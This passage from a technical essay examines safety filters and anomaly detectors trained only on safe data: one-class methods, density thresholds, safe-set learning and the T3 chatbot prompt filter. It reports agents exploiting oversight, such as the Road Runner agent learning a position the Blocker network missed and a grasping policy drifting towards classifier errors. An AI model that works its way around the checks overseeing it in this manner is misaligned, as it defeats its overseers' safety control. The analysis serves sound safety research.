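A network that maps every input to c makes the first term zero, which is equivalent to a classifier that accepts everything. Remedies include freezing part of the network, restricting its architecture and adding artificial negative examples. These prevent the network from mapping every input to c, but without negative examples, training still only pulls safe states towards c. An unsafe state scores high only if the network happens to preserve the features that distinguish it from safe states.

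### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. When trained on safe states, it learns their regularities, and the score of a new state is the squared difference between the state and its reconstruction. Without compression or some other restriction, the network could copy every input perfectly, and all scores would be zero.

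The method assumes that safe states lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space and that unsafe states lie off it. Suppose the cart's record consists of approaches with constant braking at 2 m/s². In the coordinates d and v², every recorded state lies on the line v² = 4d, so one number is enough to describe it. A stationary cart 10 metres from the wall is 9.7 units from that line. A cart 5 metres away at 7 m/s needs 6.1 metres to stop, yet it is only 7.0 units from the line. The stationary cart gets the worse score because reconstruction error measures any departure from the driver's habits, including harmless ones.

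### Density detection as classification against a reference measure

The uniform background in these methods is one of many possible reference measures. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this choice explicit. Let Q be the distribution of the recorded data, μ a reference measure that the engineer selects, and h the density of Q relative to μ. A state x is anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ for some threshold ρ > 0, so the definition of an anomaly depends on both μ and ρ.

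They then turn the problem into ordinary classification. Let s = 1/(1 + ρ). With probability s, draw a state from Q and label it +1. Otherwise, draw one from μ and label it −1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state x carries the label +1 is

P(+1 | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. The best classifier for separating the record from the background is therefore also the best density-level detector. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible classification error if and only if its accepted sets converge to {h > ρ}.

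The result justifies an old heuristic in which engineers generate artificial points, label them "abnormal" and train a standard classifier. It also provides a measurable error:

error = [1/(1 + ρ)] · Q(rejected states) + [ρ/(1 + ρ)] · μ(accepted states).

The engineer can estimate the first part from held-out safe data and compute the second from μ. But the second part is a miss rate only if unsafe states are distributed according to μ.

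In *Density Level Detection is Classification*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel compared a classifier of this kind with the one-class support vector machine. One test used 16 months of network traffic from a working computer, summarised in 11,664 hourly vectors of twelve features, with a uniform background as μ. Their classifier had the lower error at every ρ they tried. The test data contained only recorded traffic and points from the same uniform background, with no labelled intrusions, so the experiment measured how well each method found the density level, not whether either would catch an attack.

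In the theorem of Lee and colleagues, the reference measure helps the learner find a true safe set. In density-level detection, μ and ρ define the correct answer, which need not match the recoverable set. For the careful driver, h is zero at every state above v² = 4d, so an exact detector rejects those states for any choice of μ. Inside the record, the choice of μ determines which safe states look rare.

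### A change of coordinates

Suppose a record contains cart speeds between 0 and 10 m/s with density v/50, so that higher speeds are more common. A density threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject the slowest carts, those moving below 1 m/s, because the probability of such a speed is 1²/100.

If the engineer instead records u = v², which is proportional to kinetic energy, the probability that u is at most a is the probability that v is at most √a, which is a/100. The data are now uniform on [0, 100], and no speed is rarer than another by this measure. In general, the density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the rate of change, p(v)/|du/dv|, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. Recording the cube of speed, which determines the power needed to overcome air resistance, stretches the top of the scale even more.

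| Recorded quantity | Density | Speeds rejected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| v | v/50 | below 1 m/s |
| v² | 1/100 | no speed is rarer than any other |
| v³ | 1/(150v) | above 9.95 m/s |

The three rows describe the same trips, but their results differ because a plain density is a density relative to a uniform background in the chosen coordinate. A background uniform in v² has density v/50 when expressed in v, which is also the density of the record, so h equals 1 everywhere. Once the engineer fixes μ as a distribution over actual speeds, h no longer depends on the coordinate, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The engineer still has to justify μ, and the record contains no evidence favoring any row of the table.

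### Why density models can prefer foreign images

A cart has two state variables, but a robot with a camera may have thousands. Researchers hoped that neural density models would make thresholds usable on such data, but these models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on images of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower value means a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this is a difference of about 3,300 bits.

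The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the photographs than to house numbers.

A density model can behave in this way even when it is entirely correct. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away, where the log density is around 2,200 bits lower. Images from a foreign source that cluster near the centre would all have higher densities than real samples. The model would almost never generate such an image, because the region around the centre has so little volume that its total probability is negligible.

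Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap in one family of models to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that a model can assign high density but very little probability to the region around data that vary in only a few directions. They improve detection by combining the density with an estimate of how many directions the model lets data vary in around a point. Image complexity may be another cause. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the failure is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the out-of-distribution ones. *Resultant* (2024) argues that complexity cannot explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and describes the fundamental causes as unresolved.

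Many of the proposed repairs bring back the reference measure. According to *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), several of them divide the model's density by a stand-in for the distribution of foreign data. The stand-ins include a model of background statistics, a compression algorithm and a model of local pixel patterns. Each ratio is a version of Steinwart and colleagues' h with a different μ, so a repair that works for images of house numbers may fail on foreign data that its stand-in models poorly. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the problem as a motivation for new methods.

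### Learning constraints with one-class decision trees

One-class learning has also been used to learn safety constraints for reinforcement-learning agents. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) start from recorded expert behaviour and describe each state and action by a list of features. The root of the tree is a box around all the data. At each node, the algorithm estimates the density along each feature separately, cuts the box into intervals around the peaks, and keeps the feature that gives the cleanest division. The leaves are boxes, and anything outside all of them violates a constraint. The agent then trains with a cost of 1 for each violation.

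An engineer can read such a tree as a list of rules, and Baert and colleagues shorten the list after training. They count how often the learning agent breaks each rule and delete the rules it rarely breaks. They reason that an agent pursuing reward will often enter places that the expert gave up reward to avoid, and that those places are probably dangerous. This uses information that the safe record lacks, namely where the reward is. The agent must break the rules many times during training, so the method suits a simulator better than a real machine. It could also delete a valid rule about a danger that the agent seldom meets.

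In simulated tasks where a robot had to reach a goal or push a box around hazards, agents trained on the learned rules came close to the expert's reward and cost. The rules transferred poorly between tasks. Rules from the pushing task were too strict for the goal task, where average reward was 0.5 and cost 4.5, compared with 13.9 and 27.9 under the goal task's own rules. Rules from the goal task were too loose for pushing, and raised its cost from 26.2 to 54.5.

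On recordings from German motorways, the learned rules led to fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road than a hand-designed reward function. But one learned rule forbids forward speeds below 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h), so a car that slowed down for a traffic jam would break it. The rule reflects the free-flowing traffic in the demonstrations, and a safety filter that enforced it would prevent the car from slowing below that speed, which is one of the most important safe actions.

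A union of boxes is not always convex, though Baert and colleagues justify the method by stating that it is. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. In their own navigation example, the tree accepts an L-shaped region made of two rectangles, which includes the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) but excludes their midpoint, (0.4, 0.6). The error undermines their argument that a policy is safe if its average features lie inside the set, because that argument relies on convexity. In one dimension, unions of boxes are unions of intervals, which no learner can identify from safe examples alone. The depth of the tree and the smoothing of the density determine where the gaps in the set go. Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees kept the agent closer to the expert and often reduced its cost, at the risk of forbidding harmless states that the expert had not visited.

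### Limiting how much likelier an outcome can become

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes using safe examples to limit how far a system may shift the probabilities of outcomes, rather than to sort individual cases into safe and unsafe. Taylor's example is a machine that builds burritos atom by atom. The system uses a set of ordinary burritos to learn a natural distribution b over possible arrangements of atoms. It then produces burritos from another distribution f, perhaps because the machine cannot build everything that b allows.

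The *bits of unnaturalness* of f are

k = max over x of log₂ ( f(x) / b(x) ).

If F is the set of burritos that the machine can build and f is b restricted to F, then f(x) = b(x)/b(F) and k = −log₂ b(F). For example, if b(F) = 1/8, then k = 3. If the only buildable burritos contain dangerous nanomachines, b(F) is tiny and k is very large, as it should be to warn of the danger.

A limit on k also limits expected harm. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the cost of outcome x. By the definition of k, f(x) ≤ 2ᵏ b(x) for every x, so

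E_f[c] = Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ b(x) c(x) = 2ᵏ E_b[c].

At 3 bits of unnaturalness, the expected cost is at most eight times the natural one. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, including one nobody has written down. It also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because it uses a ratio of two distributions. For the cart, suppose the careful driver exceeds 6 m/s in 1% of deliveries and a learned policy does so in every delivery. The policy then has at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of unnaturalness, and the bound allows at least a hundredfold increase in expected damage.

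A rule that accepted single burritos because of their high probability would do worse. In the discussion under the post, a commenter points out that the most probable arrangements under almost any distribution are small, cold and crystalline. The centre of the high-dimensional normal distribution likewise has high density but is nothing like a typical sample.

A strict limit on k can prevent the system from doing anything except copying, because any new way of making burritos produces arrangements that were improbable before. In the cart example, any approach that the driver never made has an infinite ratio, so the limit forbids it even if it is harmless. Taylor offers no clear way to identify which deviations are safe.

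Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If each of 100 independent burritos has 1 bit of unnaturalness, the series has 100 bits. When the total harm is the sum of separate harms, it still at most doubles. But harm that depends on the combination, such as a message spread over many burritos, is bounded only by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Taylor also worries about distant side effects. Making an ordinary burrito might change the course of history for better or worse, and a single bit is enough to select the worse half of the possibilities. The bound still holds but is of little use, because the expected harm under the natural distribution is already very large.

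Finally, the guarantee covers only what the description of an outcome includes. If the files list the element and position of each atom but not its isotope, a radioactive burrito and an ordinary one have the same file, so a system could produce radioactive burritos every time and score zero bits of unnaturalness. Similarly, if the cart's record contains only distance and speed, a policy that runs on a wet floor but exactly reproduces the careful driver's distribution also scores zero, although the brakes may no longer stop the cart in time.

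## What goes wrong near the boundary of the safe set

A filter prevents accidents mainly through its decisions near the boundary of the recoverable set, where slightly higher speed or later braking turns a stop into a crash. Careful behaviour produces few examples in this region, and some of those are mislabelled. Training also steers the policy towards the classifier's mistakes, and the learned safe set can shrink as the agent gathers new data.

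### Few examples, especially in many dimensions

The careful driver never exceeds v² = 4d, so the record contains no states between that curve and the true boundary, v² = 8d. The gap is moderate for a single cart, since the highest recorded speed at every distance is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the highest recoverable speed. The record therefore covers about 71% of the recoverable set's area.

Now suppose one filter supervises 25 such carts, each with its own lane and wall. The state has 50 numbers, and the record covers (1/√2)²⁵ of the volume of the combined recoverable set, or about one part in 5,800. An engineer who knows that the carts don't affect one another can avoid this problem by checking each cart separately. This doesn't work for a robot arm, because its joints do affect one another.

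In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its boundary. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the part within 95% of the radius holds 0.95ⁿ of the volume. This is about 90% in two dimensions and about 8% in 50. If the safe set were a 50-dimensional ball and the record stopped at 95% of the radius, a filter that accepted only the recorded region would reject about 92% of the safe volume. A filter whose radius was 5% too large would accept 11.5 times the volume of the safe set, and about 91% of the volume it accepted would be unsafe.

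These are shares of volume, and a machine spends more time in some regions than in others of the same volume. A robot with 50 state variables may use only a few combinations of them in practice, which makes its problem easier than in the ball example. But a learning policy can move into combinations that the old policy never used.

A simulator that can start in any state helps, but sampling the starting states uniformly is an inefficient way to find the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, point out that uniform sampling rarely produces the informative trajectories that barely avoid a violation. Their method computes these trajectories from the dynamics. Let h be a function of the state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 in every state that is not a failure. A smooth trajectory that touches the limit h = 0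 without crossing it must run parallel to the limit at that moment, so both h and its rate of change are zero. The method finds states that meet both conditions and runs the dynamics backwards from them, using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result of optimal control, to choose the action at each moment.

For the cart, h is the distance d to the wall, and its rate of change is −v. Both are zero only when the cart is stopped at the wall. The optimal-control conditions require full braking, so τ seconds before the stop the cart was moving at 4τ m/s and was 2τ² metres from the wall. Eliminating τ gives the true boundary, v² = 8d.

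Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a racing car with eight state variables. Compared with uniform sampling, it made training converge faster, reduced failures and reconstructed the safe set more accurately. But the calculation requires the dynamics. For the cart, it uses the braking limit of 4 m/s², which is not in the careful driver's record.

### Unrecoverable states with a safe label

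The examples closest to the boundary are the most likely to be mislabeled. One such example is the last state that Xue and colleagues' robot logs before someone stops it.

One such state can make a cautious rule fail. Suppose the track has an emergency clamp that slows the cart at 8 m/s², twice as hard as its own brakes. In one delivery, the cart is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. An attendant triggers the clamp, and the cart stops in 6.25 metres. The log shows no accident, but the cart would have needed 12.5 metres to stop with its own brakes. If the filter must later work without the clamp, the cart cannot recover from the logged state.

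The new state has v²/d = 10, so the closure rule loosens from v² ≤ 4d to v² ≤ 10d. At 10 metres, it now accepts unrecoverable speeds between 8.9 and 10 m/s. The proof that the closure rule never produces a miss assumes that every label is correct, so the guarantee no longer holds after this one wrong label. A one-class method that leaves out the most unusual 1% of the record might discard the state, but this would be less likely if the attendant had to intervene in the same situation every day, because the states would then form a cluster.

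The action that makes an accident unavoidable may come long before anything looks wrong. For example, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) observe in *Trial without Error* that a player's decisive error in the video game Pong can come hundreds of frames before the lost point. They call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand can avert it. Their experiments included only catastrophes of this kind, so the human overseer could wait until the danger was imminent before intervening. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) suggests running a simulator backwards from an unsafe state to find the action after which that state became unavoidable.

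Without a simulator, an engineer can delete the end of each interrupted run. To know how much to delete, the engineer needs a limit on how long a machine can remain in unrecoverable states before it fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes such a limit, of H steps. For a cart that never exceeds 10 m/s, the limit is 2.5 seconds, because full braking for that long would stop it. Deleting the last 2.5 seconds before every intervention therefore removes all the wrong labels. It also removes the recoverable states just before them, which may be the record's only examples close to the boundary.

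### A policy that finds the classifier's mistakes

Even if a classifier is trained on correct labels and makes very few errors on the recorded data, its errors may matter a great deal when it filters a policy's actions during training, because training searches for high reward among the actions the classifier accepts.

A classifier with a low average error rate can still be very likely to accept at least one unsafe shortcut. If 5,000 different unsafe shortcuts would each increase the reward, and the classifier wrongly accepts each with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A policy that discovers an accepted shortcut can use it in every delivery.

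Saunders and colleagues observed this kind of search in the game Road Runner, where they defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. During the first few hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked dangerous actions. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions. The agent had a reason to get past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level and collect more points than it could on the second.

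The Blocker kept the death rate very low at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others on the screen, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and Sastry's team then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

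The Blocker for Pong did not have this problem. The catastrophe there was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and about 120 labelled examples were enough to train the Blocker. It stopped every attempt, including those of an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A policy can exploit a classifier only where the classifier is wrong. If the boundary is simple and the training data includes examples from both sides, the classifier may make no errors in the states the policy can reach.

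*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes the same weakness in classifiers used to reward a robot for success. It argues that only negative examples covering the entire state space can rule out exploitation of the classifier. It proposes instead to ask a person to label selected states during training.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of exploitation across successive versions of a policy. The policy controlled simulated robots that placed groceries in a basket. In each round, it made a set of attempts, and a classifier labeled each one a success or failure from the last camera images. The policy trained further on the attempts labeled successes, and the classifier retrained on its own labels. The simulator provided the true outcomes, but the classifier had no access to them. Failure here means an unfinished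 task, not an accident, but a policy can exploit a safety classifier in the same way.

In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures. The object had not reached the goal in any of the 65. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, the gripper was still holding a can at the near edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the final images differed from those of a success by a few pixels. A copy of the classifier from before the first round scored two of these failures 0.96 and 0.95, so the weakness already existed and the policy had moved towards it.

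This was hard to predict from the classifier's average performance. Over 22,800 recorded attempts, it recognised nearly every success and accepted 11% of the failures, compared with 33% in the round just described. In the runs where the classifier decided which policies to keep, its mean acceptance rate for failures rose unevenly from 5% in the first round to 32% in the sixth. Larger models did not solve the problem. The largest one tested accepted only 3% of the look-alike failures but recognised 69% of the successes across all the recorded attempts.

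In another run, the attempts collected for retraining happened to contain no failures. The retrained classifier then accepted all 36 failures of the next policy, although five other models not used in the retraining rejected every one. This failure is expected with cross-entropy loss when every label is positive. It occurred in only three rounds, all in one run, and elsewhere retraining changed few decisions about which policy to keep.

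A one-class filter has different weak points from the Blocker. It would probably have rejected the corner of the Road Runner screen if nothing in its record looked similar. It is most likely to accept unsafe states that resemble recorded ones, such as the can at the edge of the basket or the cart 1 metre from the wall at 3.5 m/s. Training will lead the agent to these states too if they offer a higher reward.

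### A boundary that shrinks during training

It is hard to start with a very strict filter and loosen it as data arrive, because the agent never collects examples of the actions that the filter blocks.

Suppose the cart's filter starts with the rule v² ≤ 4d. After each round of training, the engineer refits it to the latest data, setting the limit to exclude 1% of them, as one-class methods often do. If v²/d in each round is spread evenly between zero and the current limit, every refit multiplies the limit by 0.99. After 50 rounds the rule is about v² ≤ 2.4d, and the highest speed it allows at 10 metres has dropped from 6.3 to 4.9 m/s, although no accident or near-accident justified the change. Keeping the older data would slow the decline but not move the limit up towards the true boundary.

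*LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a more elaborate safe-set classifier. A neural network compresses each image from the robot's camera to 32 numbers. The classifier f estimates whether a state belongs to the safe set, defined as the states from which the agent has previously completed its task. If the agent could finish from a state before, it can presumably avoid trouble by doing the same again.

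The classifier trains on states from successful runs and on the rest of the data, so it is not a one-class method. Its training target for a state sₜ is

target = max( 1 if sₜ lies on a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ · f(sₜ₊₁) ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The second part helps states on failed runs that led to a promising state. If the next state scores 0.9, the present one gets a target of 0.27 with γ = 0.3, the value for a simple navigation task, or 0.81 with γ = 0.9, the value for a task in which a robot pushes three blocks. Without this correction, a run that began well and failed later would give all its early states a target of zero.

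A separate classifier learns which states violate a constraint, such as touching an obstacle, and needs examples of violations. For the navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues collected 50 successful demonstrations and 50 runs that deliberately hit the obstacle. For the pushing task, they used 500 successful runs and 300 that were random or violated a constraint. The agent uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead and looks for plans that are likely to avoid violations and end inside the safe set.

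The safe set made learning more reliable. In the pushing task, the agent succeeded in 65% of training episodes, compared with 37% when it planned without the safe set. The safe set reduced violations only slightly in this task, from 12.2% to 10.7%, but reduced them from 24.7% to 10.2% in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target.

A low threshold did not restrict exploration enough for the pushing agent to complete its task, but with too high a threshold the agent "exploited local maxima in the safe set estimation" and performed poorly. Whenever the planner finds no plan that meets the threshold, it lowers the threshold by a fifth. This keeps the agent moving but relaxes the limit just when the classifier is least confident about the available plans.

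This classifier treats a state as outside the safe set if the agent has not yet finished the task from there, even if the state is harmless. If an inexperienced agent wanders without reaching the goal, the harmless states it visits become negative examples. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that this can make the safe set collapse. They used a method similar to LS3 and varied the number of demonstrations available before training. In SimplePointBot, the simplest of their three tasks, the agent steers a point around a block to a goal.

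With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the SimplePointBot agent earned no reward. It often failed to reach the goal, and these failures shrank the safe set and lowered the estimated value of states. This discouraged exploration, so the agent reached the goal even less often. After 50 updates the safe set was almost empty, and the agent stayed near its starting point because it predicted that every move would be unsafe. In a harder version where the agent controls acceleration instead of velocity, it did not learn a reliable policy with any number of demonstrations tested.

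The remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the latest 25 episodes from the training data if the agent's return over them is too low. The remaining data then contain a larger share of successes, so the safe set still extends toward the goal. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough for SimplePointBot, and the acceleration task became learnable with 125.

The results show that failed attempts to reach the goal caused the collapse, but they do not show that the method suits a safe-only record, because Quessy and colleagues also trained on demonstrations that deliberately violated the constraints. Forgetting also removes whole episodes, including any collisions in them. The comparison measures how well the agent reaches the goal, so it does not establish whether deleting those episodes makes the agent less safe.

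A boundary can also be too tight because it reflects the skill of a policy that is still learning its task. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and so never learns to use them. They train a separate recovery policy whose only aim is to avoid failure, and judge a state by whether that policy could save the agent from there. With a perfect recovery policy, the states that pass this test make up the full recoverable set.

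Their classifier is trained on both safe and unsafe runs. It estimates a discounted risk, in which later failures count for less. Under the best recovery policy, and without randomness in the environment, this risk is 0 in every recoverable state and at least γᴴ⁻¹ in every unrecoverable one, where γ is now the discount factor. A threshold can therefore separate the two exactly if the estimates are correct. But the margin is small just beyond the boundary, where states take longest to end in a crash. With ten decisions a second, the cart's limit of 2.5 seconds gives H = 25, and with γ = 0.9 the risk in an unrecoverable state can be as low as 0.08.

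*Learning to Nudge* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a robot that has to move among closely packed objects. Its first learned boundary accepted some unsafe states and, because the policy that collected the data was poor, rejected many safe ones. The method then takes recorded states with scores close to the boundary, simulates the robot taking the safest available action from each, and relabels them according to the result. This corrects both kinds of error, but it requires a simulator that is reliable near the point of failure.

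### Where the boundary has to be accurate

Massiani and colleagues offer a more encouraging view of filters that supervise one policy, called the nominal policy, and replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Such a filter can be wrong about many states and actions without changing what the machine does.

Let π(s) be the action that the nominal policy proposes in state s, and let K be the set of state-action pairs that the filter permits. The filter chooses

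a = the action with (s, a) in K that minimises ‖a − π(s)‖².

If K were the set of all viable pairs, those that lead to a recoverable state, the filter would always choose the viable action nearest to the policy's proposal, π(s). The *critical set* contains every pair (s, a) in which s is recoverable, a is not viable, and a is at least as close to π(s) as the nearest viable action. If K wrongly includes one of these pairs, the filter could choose the unviable action because it selects for closeness to π(s).

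The theorem applies to any closed set K that contains the nearest viable action for each recoverable state. A filter based on K makes the same choices in all recoverable states as one based on the full viable set if and only if K contains no pair from the critical set. Because K contains the nearest viable action, the filter always chooses an action at least as close to π(s) as that one. An unviable action that close would belong to the critical set, so if K contains no critical pair, the filter's choice must be viable. If K does contain a critical pair, the action in that pair is at least as close to π(s) as the nearest viable one, and the filter may choose it.

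Suppose a cart is at 10 metres, moving at 8 m/s, and chooses its braking rate once a second. By the stopping-distance rule, it remains recoverable only if it brakes at about 2.8 m/s² or more during the next second. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the nearest viable action is 1.8 m/s² away, so the critical actions range from accelerating at about 0.8 m/s² to braking at just under 2.8 m/s². Accelerating at 2 m/s² would also make a crash unavoidable, but the filter can wrongly permit it without harm because braking at 2.8 m/s² is closer to the proposal.

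Every critical pair is unsafe, so the careful driver's record contains none of them. A filter that permits only recorded pairs therefore excludes the critical set, but it fails the theorem's other condition. The driver never reached 8 m/s at 10 metres, so the record lacks the braking action that the filter should choose there.

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated toy craft with one state variable, one action and a straight-line rule as the nominal policy. The learner started with a cautious estimate of the permitted set, followed the policy wherever that estimate allowed, and updated the estimate after each step. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, it had learned to keep the craft safe when starting from nearly every recoverable state. The permitted set still underestimated the viable set by 43%, but the resulting actions differed from the best ones by at most 10% of the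 action range, and by 2% on average.

The craft failed four times during training, the last time in episode 15. The learner used these failures to correct its boundary, so the experiment does not show that safe examples alone are enough. Four failures do no damage in a simulation, but for the cart they would mean four collisions with the wall.

The saving also depends on the nominal policy being predictable. In a second test, the policy chose actions at random, so every unsafe action available in a recoverable state became critical. The learner had to find almost the whole boundary, and after 197 samples it underestimated the viable set by 9%. A reinforcement-learning policy lies between these cases because it explores partly at random and changes as it learns. The critical set changes with the policy, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how many more samples a changing policy would require.

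## How detectors trained only on acceptable data perform in practice

Researchers have trained detectors on acceptable data alone for systems far more complicated than a cart, including chatbots and robot arms. A chatbot detector has to recognise harmful requests, and a robot detector has to notice when a task is going wrong. Researchers test these detectors on harmful prompts and failed runs, so the results cover misses as well as false alarms.

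### A filter that learns from safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a filter for chatbot prompts. Its name refers to the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. This region can lie far from the point of highest density, as in the high-dimensional normal distribution described earlier, so T3 compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours instead of setting a threshold on density.

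T3 first passes a prompt through three text encoders. These are neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each encoder, T3 then compares the prompt with m safe reference prompts. It draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. It draws another ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch of prompts under test. Four statistics follow from these balls:

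- *Precision* is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of safe prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km.
- *Recall* is the share of the safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if at least one safe prompt lies inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.

Ganguly and colleagues compute four statistics from each of three encoders, which gives twelve numbers per prompt. They fit either a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions, or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from safe prompts. A prompt gets a high anomaly score if its numbers are unusual under that model. They trained the main version on about 40,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot instructions, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

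### Results from 2% to 88%

The tests use two measures. *AUROC* is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *FPR@95* is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. For example, with 1,000 prompts of each kind, if the filter flags 20 safe prompts at the threshold where it catches 950 harmful ones, the FPR@95 is 2%.

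The published figures seem to measure the reverse, which is the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of the safe ones. A test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts gave 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250. Another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, gave 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but again doesn't match any whole number of safe prompts. A lower figure is better under either definition.

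The table shows results for the version with the support vector machine.

| Harmful prompts | Safe prompts | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social-media posts | general instructions | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| HILL, harmful requests phrased as study questions | Dolly instructions | 0.98 | 4.4% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | general instructions | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench, toxic subset | OR-Bench, safe subsets | 0.93 | 25.2% |
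| WildGuardMix, human-labelled test set | general instructions | 0.89 | 36.6% |
| JailbreakBench, attempts to get round safety training | general instructions | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| XSTest | general instructions | 0.58 | 87.6% |

XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. T3 apparently had the easier task of separating XSTest prompts from ordinary instructions, since Ganguly and colleagues report that the harmful half of each test came from the benchmark and the safe half from their own held-out instructions. T3 still did little better than chance, probably because a short, polite question about something dangerous has much the same form as one about anything else. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harmful text, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the same test.

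T3's results also depend on which prompts it checks together, because the size of the new prompt's ball depends on the rest of the batch. If a batch contains many posts from one harmful collection, the posts lie close to one another, so their balls are small and few safe prompts fall inside. A single harmful prompt among ordinary ones would have a larger ball and might look less unusual. On four benchmarks, precision and density alone gave an FPR@95 of 21% to 35%, while recall and coverage, which use the batch, gave at most 4%. Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into a chatbot server to measure its speed, but not its detection, and found that checking prompts in batches of 32 added at most 6% to the running time.

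Performance also depends heavily on the encoder. With larger encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%, which an engineer with only safe prompts could not have discovered.

### When safe and harmful texts come from different sources

The OffensEval result may reflect differences in the type of text rather than in harm. The harmful texts were social-media posts and the safe texts were instructions to a chatbot, so a detector could do very well on this test by recognising social-media posts, whether or not they were offensive. Such a detector would also flag harmless posts. To rule this out, the test would have needed harmless posts from the same site among its safe examples, but it took all its safe examples from the instruction collections.

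The design also favours T3 in comparisons with classifiers trained to recognise harm, because a classifier that scores only toxicity gets no benefit from the difference in style between a post and an instruction. Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, had an FPR@95 of 52% on OffensEval.

Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly every method they tried scored close to perfect when the acceptable set was mathematics problems and the other set was texts on philosophy, literature or cooking. The other texts were not dangerous, so these scores reflect only a difference in topic. A difference in topic could also contribute to T3's AUROC of more than 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, because the safe prompts in those tests were general.

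HILL looks like a harder case because its prompts disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. Ganguly and colleagues take T3's success on it as evidence that T3 can detect harm in innocent-looking questions. However, one attack method produced all 46 prompts, and the safe half of the test set came from Dolly, so T3 may have detected the method's phrasing rather than the harm. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten by the same method would show whether it had.

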